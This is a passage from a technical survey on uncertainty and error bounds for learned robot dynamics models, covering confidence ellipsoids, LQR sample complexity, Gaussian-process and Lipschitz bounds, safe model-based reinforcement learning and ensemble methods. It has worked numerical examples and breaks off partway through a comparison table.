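Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, prove that if $\theta_*$ is no longer than $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

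$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_*\|_V\le\beta,\qquad \beta=\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det V/\det(\lambda I)}}{\delta}}+\sqrt\lambda\,m ,$$

where $\|x\|_V=\sqrt{x^\top V x}$. The true $\theta_*$ thus lies in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, thin where data are plentiful and long where they are scarce. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into an error bound at any point $z$:

$$|\hat\theta^\top z-\theta_*^\top z|\le\beta\,\|z\|_{V^{-1}} .$$

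The proof is short. Substituting $y$ into the estimate gives $\hat\theta-\theta_*=V^{-1}(Z-\lambda\theta_*)$ with $Z=\sum z_i\eta_i$. The part with $\theta_*$ contributes at most $\sqrt\lambda\,m$. For the noise part, *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) sets out the standard argument. For any fixed vector $\nu$, the quantity $\exp\big(\nu^\top Z/\sigma-\tfrac12\nu^\top(V-\lambda I)\nu\big)$ has expectation at most 1. Averaging it over Gaussian $\nu$ with covariance $I/\lambda$ gives

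$$\sqrt{\frac{\det(\lambda I)}{\det V}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\|Z\|^2_{V^{-1}}}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

whose expectation is also at most 1. A non-negative quantity with that expectation exceeds $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$, and rearranging yields the first term of $\beta$. The bound is called *self-normalised* because the data matrix that measures the noise comes from the same data.

This argument requires only that each input be determined before its own noise is drawn, so the inputs need not be fixed in advance. This matters for dynamics because every outcome becomes the next input, and a policy may choose its actions based on earlier outcomes. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) points out that the textbook regression ellipsoid is invalid when the inputs are not fixed. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues name three earlier papers that got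 this wrong. Their own ellipsoid also holds at all times simultaneously, so a learner can check it after every transition.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose a robot's change in tilt depends linearly on its forward and sideways speed. The data contain 9,999 transitions at forward speed 1 and 24 at sideways speed 1. With $\lambda=1$, $m=1$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, $V$ is diagonal with entries 10,000 and 25, and $\beta=0.2\sqrt{2\ln(500/0.05)}+1=1.86$. The table shows the error bound in three directions and how 975 more transitions would change it.

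| Direction of motion | Bound now | After 975 more forward | After 975 more sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, $(1,0)$ | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Sideways, $(0,1)$ | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.061 |
| Diagonal, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.263 | 0.263 | 0.045 |

The bound is twenty times larger for sideways motion than for forward motion, so sideways data are more worth collecting. Diagonal motion has most of the uncertainty of sideways motion. The bound is proportional to speed, so it grows from 0.372 at sideways speed 1 to 1.1 at sideways speed 3. It is also conservative. For inputs fixed in advance, an ordinary 95% interval for the sideways coefficient would be about ±0.08. Part of the difference arises because the bound remains valid when inputs depend on earlier outcomes and when the estimate is checked repeatedly. More than half of the 0.372 comes from the term $\sqrt\lambda\,m$, which a smaller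 $\lambda$ would reduce.

### From an error bound to a controller

In *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues suggested that their confidence sets might also serve in linear control. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, took a different set of bounds all the way from data to a guaranteed controller. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard problem in control theory. The system follows

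$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t ,$$

with $n$ state variables in $x$, $p$ controls in $u$ and Gaussian noise $w$, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the controls. If $A$ and $B$ are known, the best policy is $u=Kx$ for a fixed matrix $K$, which standard formulas provide. Dean and colleagues treat $A$ and $B$ as unknown.

They start $N$ separate runs of the real system from $x=0$, apply random controls for $T$ steps, and fit $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ by least squares. They then need bounds $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ on the errors, measured by how far an error matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Their theorem for $B$ says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

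$$\|\hat B-B\|\le\frac{16\,\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\ln(36/\delta)}{N}} ,$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the noise and the random controls. The bound for $A$ has the same form, except that $\sigma_u$ gives way to a measure of how strongly the controls and noise move the state in its least responsive direction. To keep the observations independent, the proof uses only the last transition of each run and discards the rest.

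The theorem's constants are large. Their test system has three weakly coupled units that drift away from zero by about 1% per step, with one control each and $\sigma_w=\sigma_u=1$. At 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 119 runs, and with 120 runs it bounds the error in $B$ by 11.2. But $B$ is the identity matrix, which has norm 1, and least squares on all the transitions from 120 six-step runs would typically have an error of about 0.1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 1.5 million runs.

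A second theorem uses the recorded inputs. Its bound has the same form as the confidence ellipsoid, with $\sigma_w\big(\sqrt{n+p}+\sqrt n+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\big)$ in place of $\beta$. For 120 independent transitions with typical inputs, it lowers the bound on $B$ from 11.2 to roughly 0.6. The theorem still requires independent samples, and consecutive steps of one run are not independent.

For practical use, Dean and colleagues turn to the *bootstrap*. They treat $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ as the true matrices, simulate a new data set of the same size, refit the matrices and record how far the new estimates are from $\hat A$ and $\hat B$. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the distances as the error estimate. The method uses every transition. On the test system, the bootstrap estimates were about twice the true errors. In further tests on randomly generated systems,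 they report that the theoretical bounds would be "orders of magnitude larger" than the true errors, while the bootstrap estimates stayed close to them. They don't prove that the bootstrap holds for their finite data sets, and they recommend the theoretical bounds for mission-critical systems.

The last step is to design a controller that tolerates the error. On the real system, the model error acts as an extra disturbance proportional to the state and the controls. Let $M$ be the largest factor by which the controlled model amplifies a disturbance. If

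$$\rho=(\epsilon_A+\epsilon_B\|K\|)\,M<1 ,$$

the disturbance that the error creates is too weak to sustain itself, and the controller is guaranteed to stabilise the real system. Its real cost is then at most $1/(1-\rho)$ times its cost in the model, with cost measured as the square root of the average quadratic cost. Dean and colleagues search for a controller that minimises an upper bound of this kind. When the error bounds are large, this favours controllers that damp disturbances quickly, even at the price of more control effort.

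They also show that the resulting controller's relative excess cost over the best controller for the true system is at most $5(\epsilon_A+\epsilon_B\|K_\star\|)M_\star$, provided that this is at most 1. Stars mark quantities for the best controller. The bound shrinks like $\sqrt{(n+p)/N}$ as the number of runs $N$ grows. On the test system, the best controller reduces a deviation by only about 3% per step, so $M_\star$ is about 32 and the bound holds only if the combined model error is below about 0.006. Guaranteeing that with the error theorems from the same work takes nearly 50 million runs.

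Their experiments needed far fewer runs. After 60, a naive controller, designed as if the model were exact, stabilised the true system in about 80 of 100 repetitions. This fits the numbers above, since with a margin of about 3% per step and typical errors of about 0.02 in each entry of $\hat A$, an unlucky combination of errors is enough to make the system unstable. The naive method gives no warning when this happens. The robust method reports that it can't find a controller if the error bounds are too large, and any controller it returns stabilises the true system as long as the bounds are correct. But when the naive controller worked, it often had a lower cost than the robust one. Minimising the model's cost subject only to a stability requirement gave controllers that performed nearly ten times better than minimising the full upper bound, although Dean and colleagues have no end-to-end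 cost guarantee for that variant.

### Systems that are neither small nor linear

Dividing each of the quadruped's 45 state variables into ten intervals would give $10^{45}$ cells to count, and a linear model of its legs is misspecified. Misspecification is the more dangerous problem because the bound doesn't reflect it. Suppose the true outcome is $|x|$, which has a kink at zero as a contact does, and the data are a million points spread evenly between −1 and 1, with noise of 0.1. The best straight line is flat at 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 at $x=1$. With $\lambda=m=1$, the ellipsoid gives an error bound of 0.003 there. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the true outcome is linear, but a user who sees only the bound would trust the model. The bootstrap also misses this error, because it simulates data from the fitted linear model.

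Defenders of these methods reply that real systems have structure, and that the same proofs work on the structured version. In a *factored* system, for example, each state variable depends on only a few others. Twenty yes-or-no variables make about a million states, and for an L1 error of 0.1 the counting bound requires 145 million samples per state-action pair. If each variable's next value depends on four known variables, and the variables change independently of one another given the current state, there are only 320 small tables to fill per action. Together these tables require about 240 million samples, fewer than two state-action pairs require without the structure. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, list factored systems among those for which a learner can identify, from few samples, where its predictions are not yet reliable.

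Brunskill and colleagues assume instead that states fall into a few *types*, such as kinds of terrain. For each type and action, the next state is the current one plus a fixed offset and Gaussian noise. The learner counts visits per type instead of per state, and the experience it needs grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. They tested this on a driving problem built from recorded car trajectories and on a small robot crossing varied terrain. The method relies on strong assumptions, including that the learner knows every state's type in advance. Finding a good policy in the learned model can also still take computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

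The ellipsoid also applies to curved relationships if $z$ contains features of the state and action, such as squares and products, because the proof only needs the outcome to be linear in $z$. For the quadruped's 45 state variables and 12 actions, there are 1,711 features up to second order, and the worst-case $\beta$ grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) is part of a line of work on bounds that don't depend directly on that number. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) relaxes an assumption about control, dealing with learning when no stabilising controller is available at the start. These results strengthen the linear theory, but someone still has to choose features that can express the true dynamics, and no finite list of squares and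 products reproduces a kink exactly.

Dean and colleagues point out that their controller design does not rely on the model error being linear, or even on it being the same from one step to the next. It only needs the error to stay below $\epsilon_A$ times the size of the state plus $\epsilon_B$ times the size of the controls. A mildly nonlinear system meets that condition if the engineer makes $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ large enough to cover the nonlinear part. This seems the best reply to the objection, but the theorems and the bootstrap account only for the error from having too little data on a linear system, so the engineer has to set the extra margin from knowledge of the machine.

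## Bounds from smoothness: Gaussian processes and Lipschitz constants

Counting requires a small set of states, and linear regression can be used only when the features are known. A weaker assumption is that the model's error is smooth, meaning that a small change in the state or action changes it only slightly. An error measured at one state then bounds the error at nearby states, whatever form the true dynamics take. The bound loosens with distance from the data, and someone has to supply a limit on how fast the error can change.

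### How far one data point reaches

The simplest such number is a *Lipschitz constant*. A function $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $\|h(z)-h(z')\|\le L\|z-z'\|$ for every pair of inputs. Write $z$ for a state and action together and $e(z)=f(z)-\hat f(z)$ for the model's error. If $e$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and $\bar z$ is a data point, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|e(z)\|\le\|e(\bar z)\|+L\,\|z-\bar z\| .$$

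This requires a deterministic system measured without noise, since otherwise nobody can observe $e(\bar z)$.

Suppose the error at the data points is at most 0.01, $L$ is 2, and we can tolerate an error of 0.05. The bound stays within tolerance up to a distance of $(0.05-0.01)/2=0.02$ from a data point. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, each point takes care of a small cube with sides of 0.04. Filling a unit cube then takes 25 points along each side, or 15,625 in three dimensions and about 244 million in six. (With straight-line distance, a regular grid needs 85,184 and about 57 billion.)

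Here $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's error, not of the dynamics, so a model that captures most of the variation in the dynamics makes $L$ smaller. The table shows the effect of reducing $L$ tenfold. The last column is for the quadruped, which has 57 state and action variables.

| Lipschitz constant of the error | Radius | Points in 3 dimensions | In 6 | In 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 15,625 | 244 million | $5\times10^{79}$ |
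| 0.2 | 0.2 | 27 | 729 | $2\times10^{27}$ |

No practical dataset will fill a 57-dimensional cube in either case, so the bound can be useful in a system of that size only close to the paths in the data.

### Planning inside a trusted region

Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, build a planner that stays close to those paths. To estimate $L$, they first draw pairs of fresh samples, divide the difference in error by the distance between the two points, and keep the largest ratio in each batch. These maxima cannot exceed the true constant and may fall below it, so they extrapolate with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the batch maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution, its finite upper limit is the Lipschitz constant. They fit the distribution, run a standard goodness-of-fit test, and add a margin so that the estimate exceeds the true constant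 with a chosen probability, 97.5% in their experiments. The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for the model itself, so the overall confidence is $0.975^3$, or about 93%.

The trusted region consists of balls of radius $r$ around the training points, leaving out points where the model did unusually badly. Inside it the error is at most

$$\epsilon=L\,b+e_T ,$$

where $e_T$ is the largest error at the remaining training points and $b$ is the farthest that any point in the region lies from one of them.

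The planner grows a tree of states by trying random actions in the model. It keeps a step only if the state and action lie within $r-\epsilon$ of a training point and no obstacle lies within $\epsilon$ of the planned state. It also checks that the robot can correct itself: from anywhere within $\epsilon$ of the planned state, some action must lead, according to the model, exactly to the next planned state. This last check stops errors from accumulating. In a rollout where every step multiplies the inherited error by $g$, it amounts to setting $g=0$, so the robot stays within $\epsilon$ of the plan however long the plan is. (The published checks leave a margin for drift in the state but not for the change in the action, so a corrected step could in principle land just outside the trusted region.)

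Knuth and colleagues tested this in simulation against a planner that skipped the checks on the region and the corrections. The robots used the same kind of feedback while moving under both planners.

| System | Training samples | Guaranteed error $\epsilon$ | Worst tracking error | Worst without the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | 9 million | 0.134 | 0.011 | 153 |
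| Robot arm, 7 joints | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The guarantee held in all 195 runs. The quadrotor followed 500 plans among obstacles without a collision. The arm reached from below a table to above it in all 20 attempts, with a worst error of 0.107, within the guaranteed bound of 0.111. The corrections mattered as much as the region. When the team executed the two-dimensional plans without the corrections, the largest deviation averaged 12.8.

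The arm needed only 2,475 samples in 14 dimensions because the samples came from an expert's movements and small perturbations of them, and the plans stayed close to those samples. But the method requires at least as many controls as state variables, and the quadruped has 12 controls for 45 state variables. The quadrotor qualifies only because its model has six independent controls and treats position and orientation as the whole state, whereas a real quadrotor has four rotors and a state that includes velocity.

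### Gaussian processes

*Gaussian process regression* handles noisy data. The user chooses a *kernel* $k(z,z')$ instead of a limit on the slope. The kernel sets how closely the outcomes at two points should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, $\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is the *length-scale*. Each coordinate of the next state gets its own regression.

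Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of data points, $k_n(z)$ the vector of kernel values between $z$ and the $n$ data points, and $y$ the observed outcomes. The prediction $\mu_n$ and its posterior standard deviation $\sigma_n$ are

$$\mu_n(z)=k_n(z)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_n^2(z)=k(z,z)-k_n(z)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

With the kernel fixed, $\sigma_n$ depends only on where the inputs lie, not on the outcomes $y$, so it does not grow when an outcome is far from the prediction.

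Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, turn $\sigma_n$ into an error bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $z$ and every $n$ at once,

$$|f(z)-\mu_n(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(z),\qquad \beta_n=B+R\sqrt{2\big(I_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

$R$ is the noise level, and the noise must satisfy the same tail condition as in the linear bound. $I_n$ is the *maximum information gain*, the most information about $f$ that $n$ noisy observations could provide if placed anywhere in the domain. For the squared-exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, it grows no faster than $(\ln n)^{d+1}$, up to a constant factor.

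$B$ is an upper limit on the *function norm* of $f$, which measures how rough $f$ is relative to the chosen kernel. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains that $f$ can be broken into slowly and quickly varying components, and that the quickly varying ones add far more to the norm. For the squared-exponential kernel, a norm of at most $B$ implies a Lipschitz constant of at most $B/\ell$, so this assumption is stronger than the earlier one. The theorem extends the confidence ellipsoid for linear models to infinitely many features, with $B$ replacing the limit on the length of $\theta_*$. *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses a bound of the same form for transition dynamics.

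Suppose someone has observed one state and action 99 times, with $B=1$, $R=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$, an assumed information gain of 10, and $\lambda\approx1$ as the theorem prescribes. Then $\beta_n=1+0.1\sqrt{28}=1.53$.

| Distance from the data | Posterior standard deviation | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| $\ell/2$ | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| $\ell$ | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| $2\ell$ | 0.99 | 1.52 |

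If $f$ has norm at most 1, its values lie between −1 and 1, so predicting zero everywhere has an error of at most 1. At distances beyond about three quarters of a length-scale, the bound exceeds 1.

A bound on the norm can also exclude functions that satisfy a Lipschitz bound. The function $|x|$, on which the linear model failed because of the kink, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. But every function with a finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel is infinitely differentiable, so no finite $B$ is large enough for $|x|$. Rougher kernels, such as some in the Matérn family, allow kinks. A jump violates the Lipschitz assumption as well, and many models treat the velocity of a foot as jumping when it hits the ground.

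### Growing a region that is certified safe

An error bound can be used to show that a policy will not crash the machine, as well as to penalise rewards. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) uses such a bound to learn where a system is safe while, with high probability, staying inside the safe region. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, also improve the policy while learning.

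They use a *Lyapunov function* $v(s)$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Energy often serves. If every step lowers $v$ at all states with $v(s)\le c$, a run that starts among those states never leaves them and eventually reaches the goal. Since the true next state is unknown, Berkenkamp and colleagues require the decrease even in the worst case that the error bound allows:

$$v\big(\mu_n(s,a)\big)+L_v\,\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)<v(s),$$

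where $L_v$ is the Lipschitz constant of $v$. Say $v$ is 1 now, the model predicts 0.9 for the next step, $L_v=1$ and $\beta_n=2$. The step passes if $\sigma_n$ is 0.04, because the worst case is 0.98, and fails if $\sigma_n$ is 0.06. A computer can check only finitely many states, so they check a grid and demand an additional margin, again from Lipschitz constants, to cover the states in between.

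Learning starts from a policy that is safe in a small region. The algorithm considers the state-action pairs from which the system will provably stay in the region and takes a measurement at the one with the largest uncertainty. It then updates the model and the policy, and enlarges the region if it can now certify more states. For an idealised version, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the certified region always lies inside the true safe region and no measurement takes the system out of it. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, the algorithm explores at least as much as an algorithm that starts from the same region and is given the outcomes there to within a fixed accuracy. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, a given Lyapunov function and a known $B$.

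They demonstrated a practical variant on a simulated inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and one input, torque. The motor is too weak to bring the pendulum back upright once it tilts beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown substantially and still lay inside the true one, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen.

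However, the experiment did not use the theorem's $\beta_n$. Berkenkamp and colleagues considered it too conservative and set $\beta_n=2$, which they describe as giving high probability at each state separately rather than at all states jointly. A run stays safe only if the bound holds at every state it passes through, so the pendulum's success supports the algorithm but does not test the guarantee. The grid is also practical only for systems with a few state variables.

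Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, check a finished policy instead, using a neural network model. They estimate an interval for the model's error in each state variable from validation data and treat the error as an adversarial disturbance that can take any value in those intervals at any moment. They then compute the *forward reachable tube*, the set of all states the system could reach from given starting states within a fixed time. If the tube touches an unsafe region, they work backwards from that region to find the starting states that could lead into it. The policy can still run from the other starting states.

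The intervals are worst-case constants, the same at every state, so they can be used to verify a policy but not to steer it. If the policy visits states missing from the validation data, the true error may lie outside the intervals, and a check of the tube can miss a crash.

### Where the constants come from

All these guarantees depend on a constant ($L$, $B$ or the length-scale) that nobody has measured. Estimating it from the data runs into the original problem, because the true dynamics could contain a bump between the data points. The largest observed slope is only a lower limit on $L$. Likewise, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out, finite data generally give only an underestimate of the function norm. Using either estimate can make the error bound smaller than the true error. In the worked example, if $L$ is really 4 and not 2, the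 error at a distance of 0.02 can reach 0.09, almost twice the tolerance.

Extreme value theory does not remove this problem. Its result holds in the limit of infinitely large batches, and the goodness-of-fit test examines only the sampled slopes. Knuth and colleagues used 1,000 samples to estimate $L$ on their two-dimensional system. If the error has a steep bump in one ten-thousandth of the domain, 1,000 uniform samples miss it about nine times in ten, and when they do, the test cannot detect the bump.

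With Gaussian processes, the usual practice is to choose the length-scale that makes the observed data most likely, then compute the bound as if that value were known. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) still describes this procedure. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) explain why it tends to produce overconfidence in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*. When data are few, short and long length-scales fit them almost equally well, and if the chosen one is too long, $\sigma_n$ grows too slowly away from the data.

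*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) first addresses the common practice of setting $\beta$ by hand, which voids the theorem. It replaces the maximum information gain, which is hard to compute, with a quantity computed from the actual data points. In tests with 50 noisy observations and a known norm, this gave values of $\beta$ between 4.2 and 5.0 for failure probabilities from 10% down to 0.01%. The true function stayed inside the band in all tests, which covered 50 functions with 10,000 data sets each. A rigorous $\beta$ therefore need not be enormous, at least in one dimension and with $B$ given.

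Fiedler and colleagues then deliberately assumed a length-scale of 0.5 when the true value was 0.2. The band should have failed at most once in 1,000 data sets, but it failed more often than that for 12 of the 50 functions. Nothing in the output indicated the error, and $\beta$ was even slightly smaller than before. Assuming too short a length-scale is safer, but the same function can have a larger norm under the shorter length-scale, so $B$ has to grow by a factor of up to $(\ell_{\text{true}}/\ell_{\text{assumed}})^{d/2}$. The paper's statement that the bound holds unchanged in this case is therefore not quite right. For a true length-scale of 0.5 and an assumed one of 0.2, the maximum factor is 1.6 in one dimension and 15.6 in six.

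They also derive a bound that tolerates a wrong kernel if the user can bound how far it is from the right one. The resulting band contained the true function in every repetition, but it was about 95 wide on average. An example function they plot has a norm of 2, which already confines it to the range from −2 to 2, so a band that wide adds no information about it.

Capone and colleagues treat the length-scale as uncertain. They start from a prior distribution over length-scales, update it with the data, and take a range that contains the true value with, say, 95% probability. Their bound uses $\sigma_n$ for the shortest length-scales in that range, with a larger multiplier. On Sarcos, a standard robot-arm data set with 21 inputs, they trained on 850 points. 98% of test outcomes fell outside the ordinary Gaussian process's band, and 8% fell outside theirs. With 10,000 training points, the figures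 were 97% and 1%. The band is for the noise-free function and the test outcomes contain noise, so some of these misses are probably due to noise rather than model error. On Boston house prices, with 450 training points, the improvement was smaller, from 48% to 35%.

These experiments don't use the theorem's multiplier either. It contains the term $2\|y\|/\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, which is 583 for 850 outcomes of typical size 1 and noise of 0.1. Capone and colleagues call the theoretical values very high and instead use a band of $\sqrt2$ posterior standard deviations for all methods. Their guarantee also assumes that the true function is a random draw from a Gaussian process whose length-scales come from the stated prior, which they find easier to justify than assuming a known $B$. They know of no equivalent method for a fixed function with a bounded norm. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian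 Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) had already used the random-draw assumption to derive a Lipschitz constant that holds with high probability, but it assumed the kernel was known.

Later work has improved other parts of the bound more than this one. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) extends the bounds to more kinds of noise. In a safe-control test, the controller using its new bound succeeded less often than the one using Fiedler and colleagues' bound when data were scarce, by less than 1.1%, and more often when data were plentiful. Better treatment of the noise doesn't help a user choose $B$ or the kernel. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both assume a known kernel and a known limit on the norm.

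Two newer methods use the data to obtain $B$. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* extrapolates from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as points are added, which helps only if the function is no rougher between the points than the trend suggests. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) mentions a simpler option, multiplying the norm of the fitted function by a safety factor, but describes finding a reliable bound that isn't too conservative as an open problem. Conformal calibration avoids these constants by comparing predictions with held-out outcomes, but its basic guarantee holds on average over situations like those in the data, not at every state.

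*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends the assumption by arguing that no policy can be certified as safe without some structural knowledge of the dynamics. That is correct, but it justifies only having an assumption, not any particular value of $B$. An engineer who knows the range of possible masses and friction coefficients can often work out how fast the error of a physics-based model could change, and so defend a value of $L$. Fiedler and colleagues leave to future work the problem of turning engineering knowledge into a number for the norm of an unknown function under a squared-exponential kernel.

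## Disagreement between several trained models as the error estimate

An engineer can also estimate the model's error by training the same kind of network several times and measuring how much the networks' predictions differ at a given state and action. This ensemble method doesn't require choosing a value of $L$ or a kernel, and it works with as many state variables as the network can handle.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) chose neural networks over Gaussian processes. Gaussian processes learn quickly from little data, but they scale poorly with dimension, and their usual kernels don't suit a robot whose feet strike the ground. Neural networks can represent contact and learn from large data sets, but they overfit small ones, so Chua and colleagues trained five networks instead of one.

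### Why the copies differ

Training starts a network from random weights and adjusts them until its predictions match the recordings. Many settings of the weights fit the recordings about equally well. They all have to give similar predictions near the data, because training corrects any that don't, but nothing corrects the predictions far from the data, so those depend on the random starting weights.

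Many users add a second source of variation by resampling the data, which is another form of the bootstrap. Each network, or *member*, gets its own data set of $N$ transitions, drawn at random with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. Each data set contains about 63% of the recorded transitions, some more than once. A prediction that depends on only a few transitions will then vary between members.

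The size of this variation is easy to calculate for linear models. In the earlier example of a robot's tilt, with 9,999 forward transitions, 24 sideways ones and noise of 0.2, resampled fits would differ by about $0.2/\sqrt{9999}=0.002$ in the forward coefficient and $0.2/\sqrt{24}=0.041$ in the sideways one. The confidence ellipsoid gave the same twenty-to-one ratio. Neural networks have no such formula, so experiments have to test whether their spread grows where the error grows.

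### Probabilistic ensembles

Each of Chua and colleagues' networks has two outputs per state variable, the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian prediction. For an observed outcome $y$, training minimises

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma^2 .$$

Increasing $\sigma^2$ reduces the first term and increases the second. Where the squared residual averages $r^2$, the best choice is $\sigma^2=r^2$, so the predicted variance near the data approaches the average squared residual. If the model fits well there, this average is the noise variance. Chua and colleagues therefore use the predicted variance for aleatoric uncertainty and the differences between members for epistemic uncertainty. They also warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data, which can disrupt planning.

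Their algorithm, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), plans with these networks and never trains a policy. From the current state, it simulates many copies of the robot, called particles, under a candidate sequence of actions. It looks for the sequence with the highest average predicted reward, applies the first action and plans again. PETS doesn't subtract an error estimate from this average. If only one of five networks predicts a reward for a plan, that reward adds about a fifth of its value to the average.

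A particle can keep one member for the whole simulation or switch to a random member at every step, and the choice affects the spread of long rollouts. Suppose the members' predictions of one variable differ persistently, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, and nothing damps or amplifies the difference. After 100 steps, the standard deviation across particles is 1.0 if they keep their members but 0.1 if they switch, because switching makes the offsets partly cancel. The true dynamics don't change from step to step, which is an argument for keeping the same member.

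On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS matched the final performance of methods that learn without a dynamics model. It needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two widely used methods of that kind.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of ensemble to train a policy. Its method, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones. Each rollout starts from a state the real system has visited and continues for $k$ steps, with a randomly chosen ensemble member making each prediction. Errors accumulate over only $k$ steps, even if the task lasts a thousand.

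Janner and colleagues bound the gap between the return from such rollouts and the real return. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance between the new policy's actions and the old one's, and $\epsilon'$ the model's error under the new policy. Their bound simplifies to

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon'}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Lengthening the rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the first term by $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and raises the second by $\epsilon'/(1-\gamma)$. The extra step therefore improves the bound when $\gamma^k>\epsilon'/\epsilon_\pi$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half the policy change, 11 steps if it is nine tenths of the policy change, and zero if the two are equal.

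The worst-case theory sets $\epsilon'$ to the error on the old policy's data plus $2\epsilon_\pi$. That is always larger than $\epsilon_\pi$, so under this theory the model should never be used. Janner and colleagues instead measured how fast the error grew as the policy changed, and with enough data it grew slowly enough to justify short rollouts. They report that combining an ensemble with short rollouts was enough to prevent model exploitation. But their algorithm, MBPO, keeps collecting real data, which can correct the model wherever the policy goes, and an offline learner can't do this.

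### Three formulas for one ensemble

Offline methods turn the ensemble into an explicit error estimate. For one state variable and $B$ members with means $\mu_i$, standard deviations $\sigma_i$ and average mean $\bar\mu$, three of these estimates are

$$u_{\text{MOPO}}=\max_i\,\sigma_i,\qquad u_{\text{MOReL}}=\max_{i,j}\,|\mu_i-\mu_j|,\qquad u_{\text{RWM-U}}=\frac1B\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

MOPO subtracts its estimate from the reward, and so does RWM-U, the Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model. MOReL labels a state-action pair unknown when its estimate exceeds a threshold that the user sets. (The formula in *MOPO* contains the covariance matrix, but the text calls the result a standard deviation, which is the version used here.)

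The table applies all three to an invented three-model ensemble that predicts a robot's forward speed. The recordings contain plenty of trotting and gravel, very few slips, and no stumbles or steep slopes.

| Situation | Means | Standard deviations | Error of average prediction | MOPO | MOReL | RWM-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trot | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00007 |
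| Loose gravel | 0.38, 0.40, 0.42 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.0003 |
| Slip | 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
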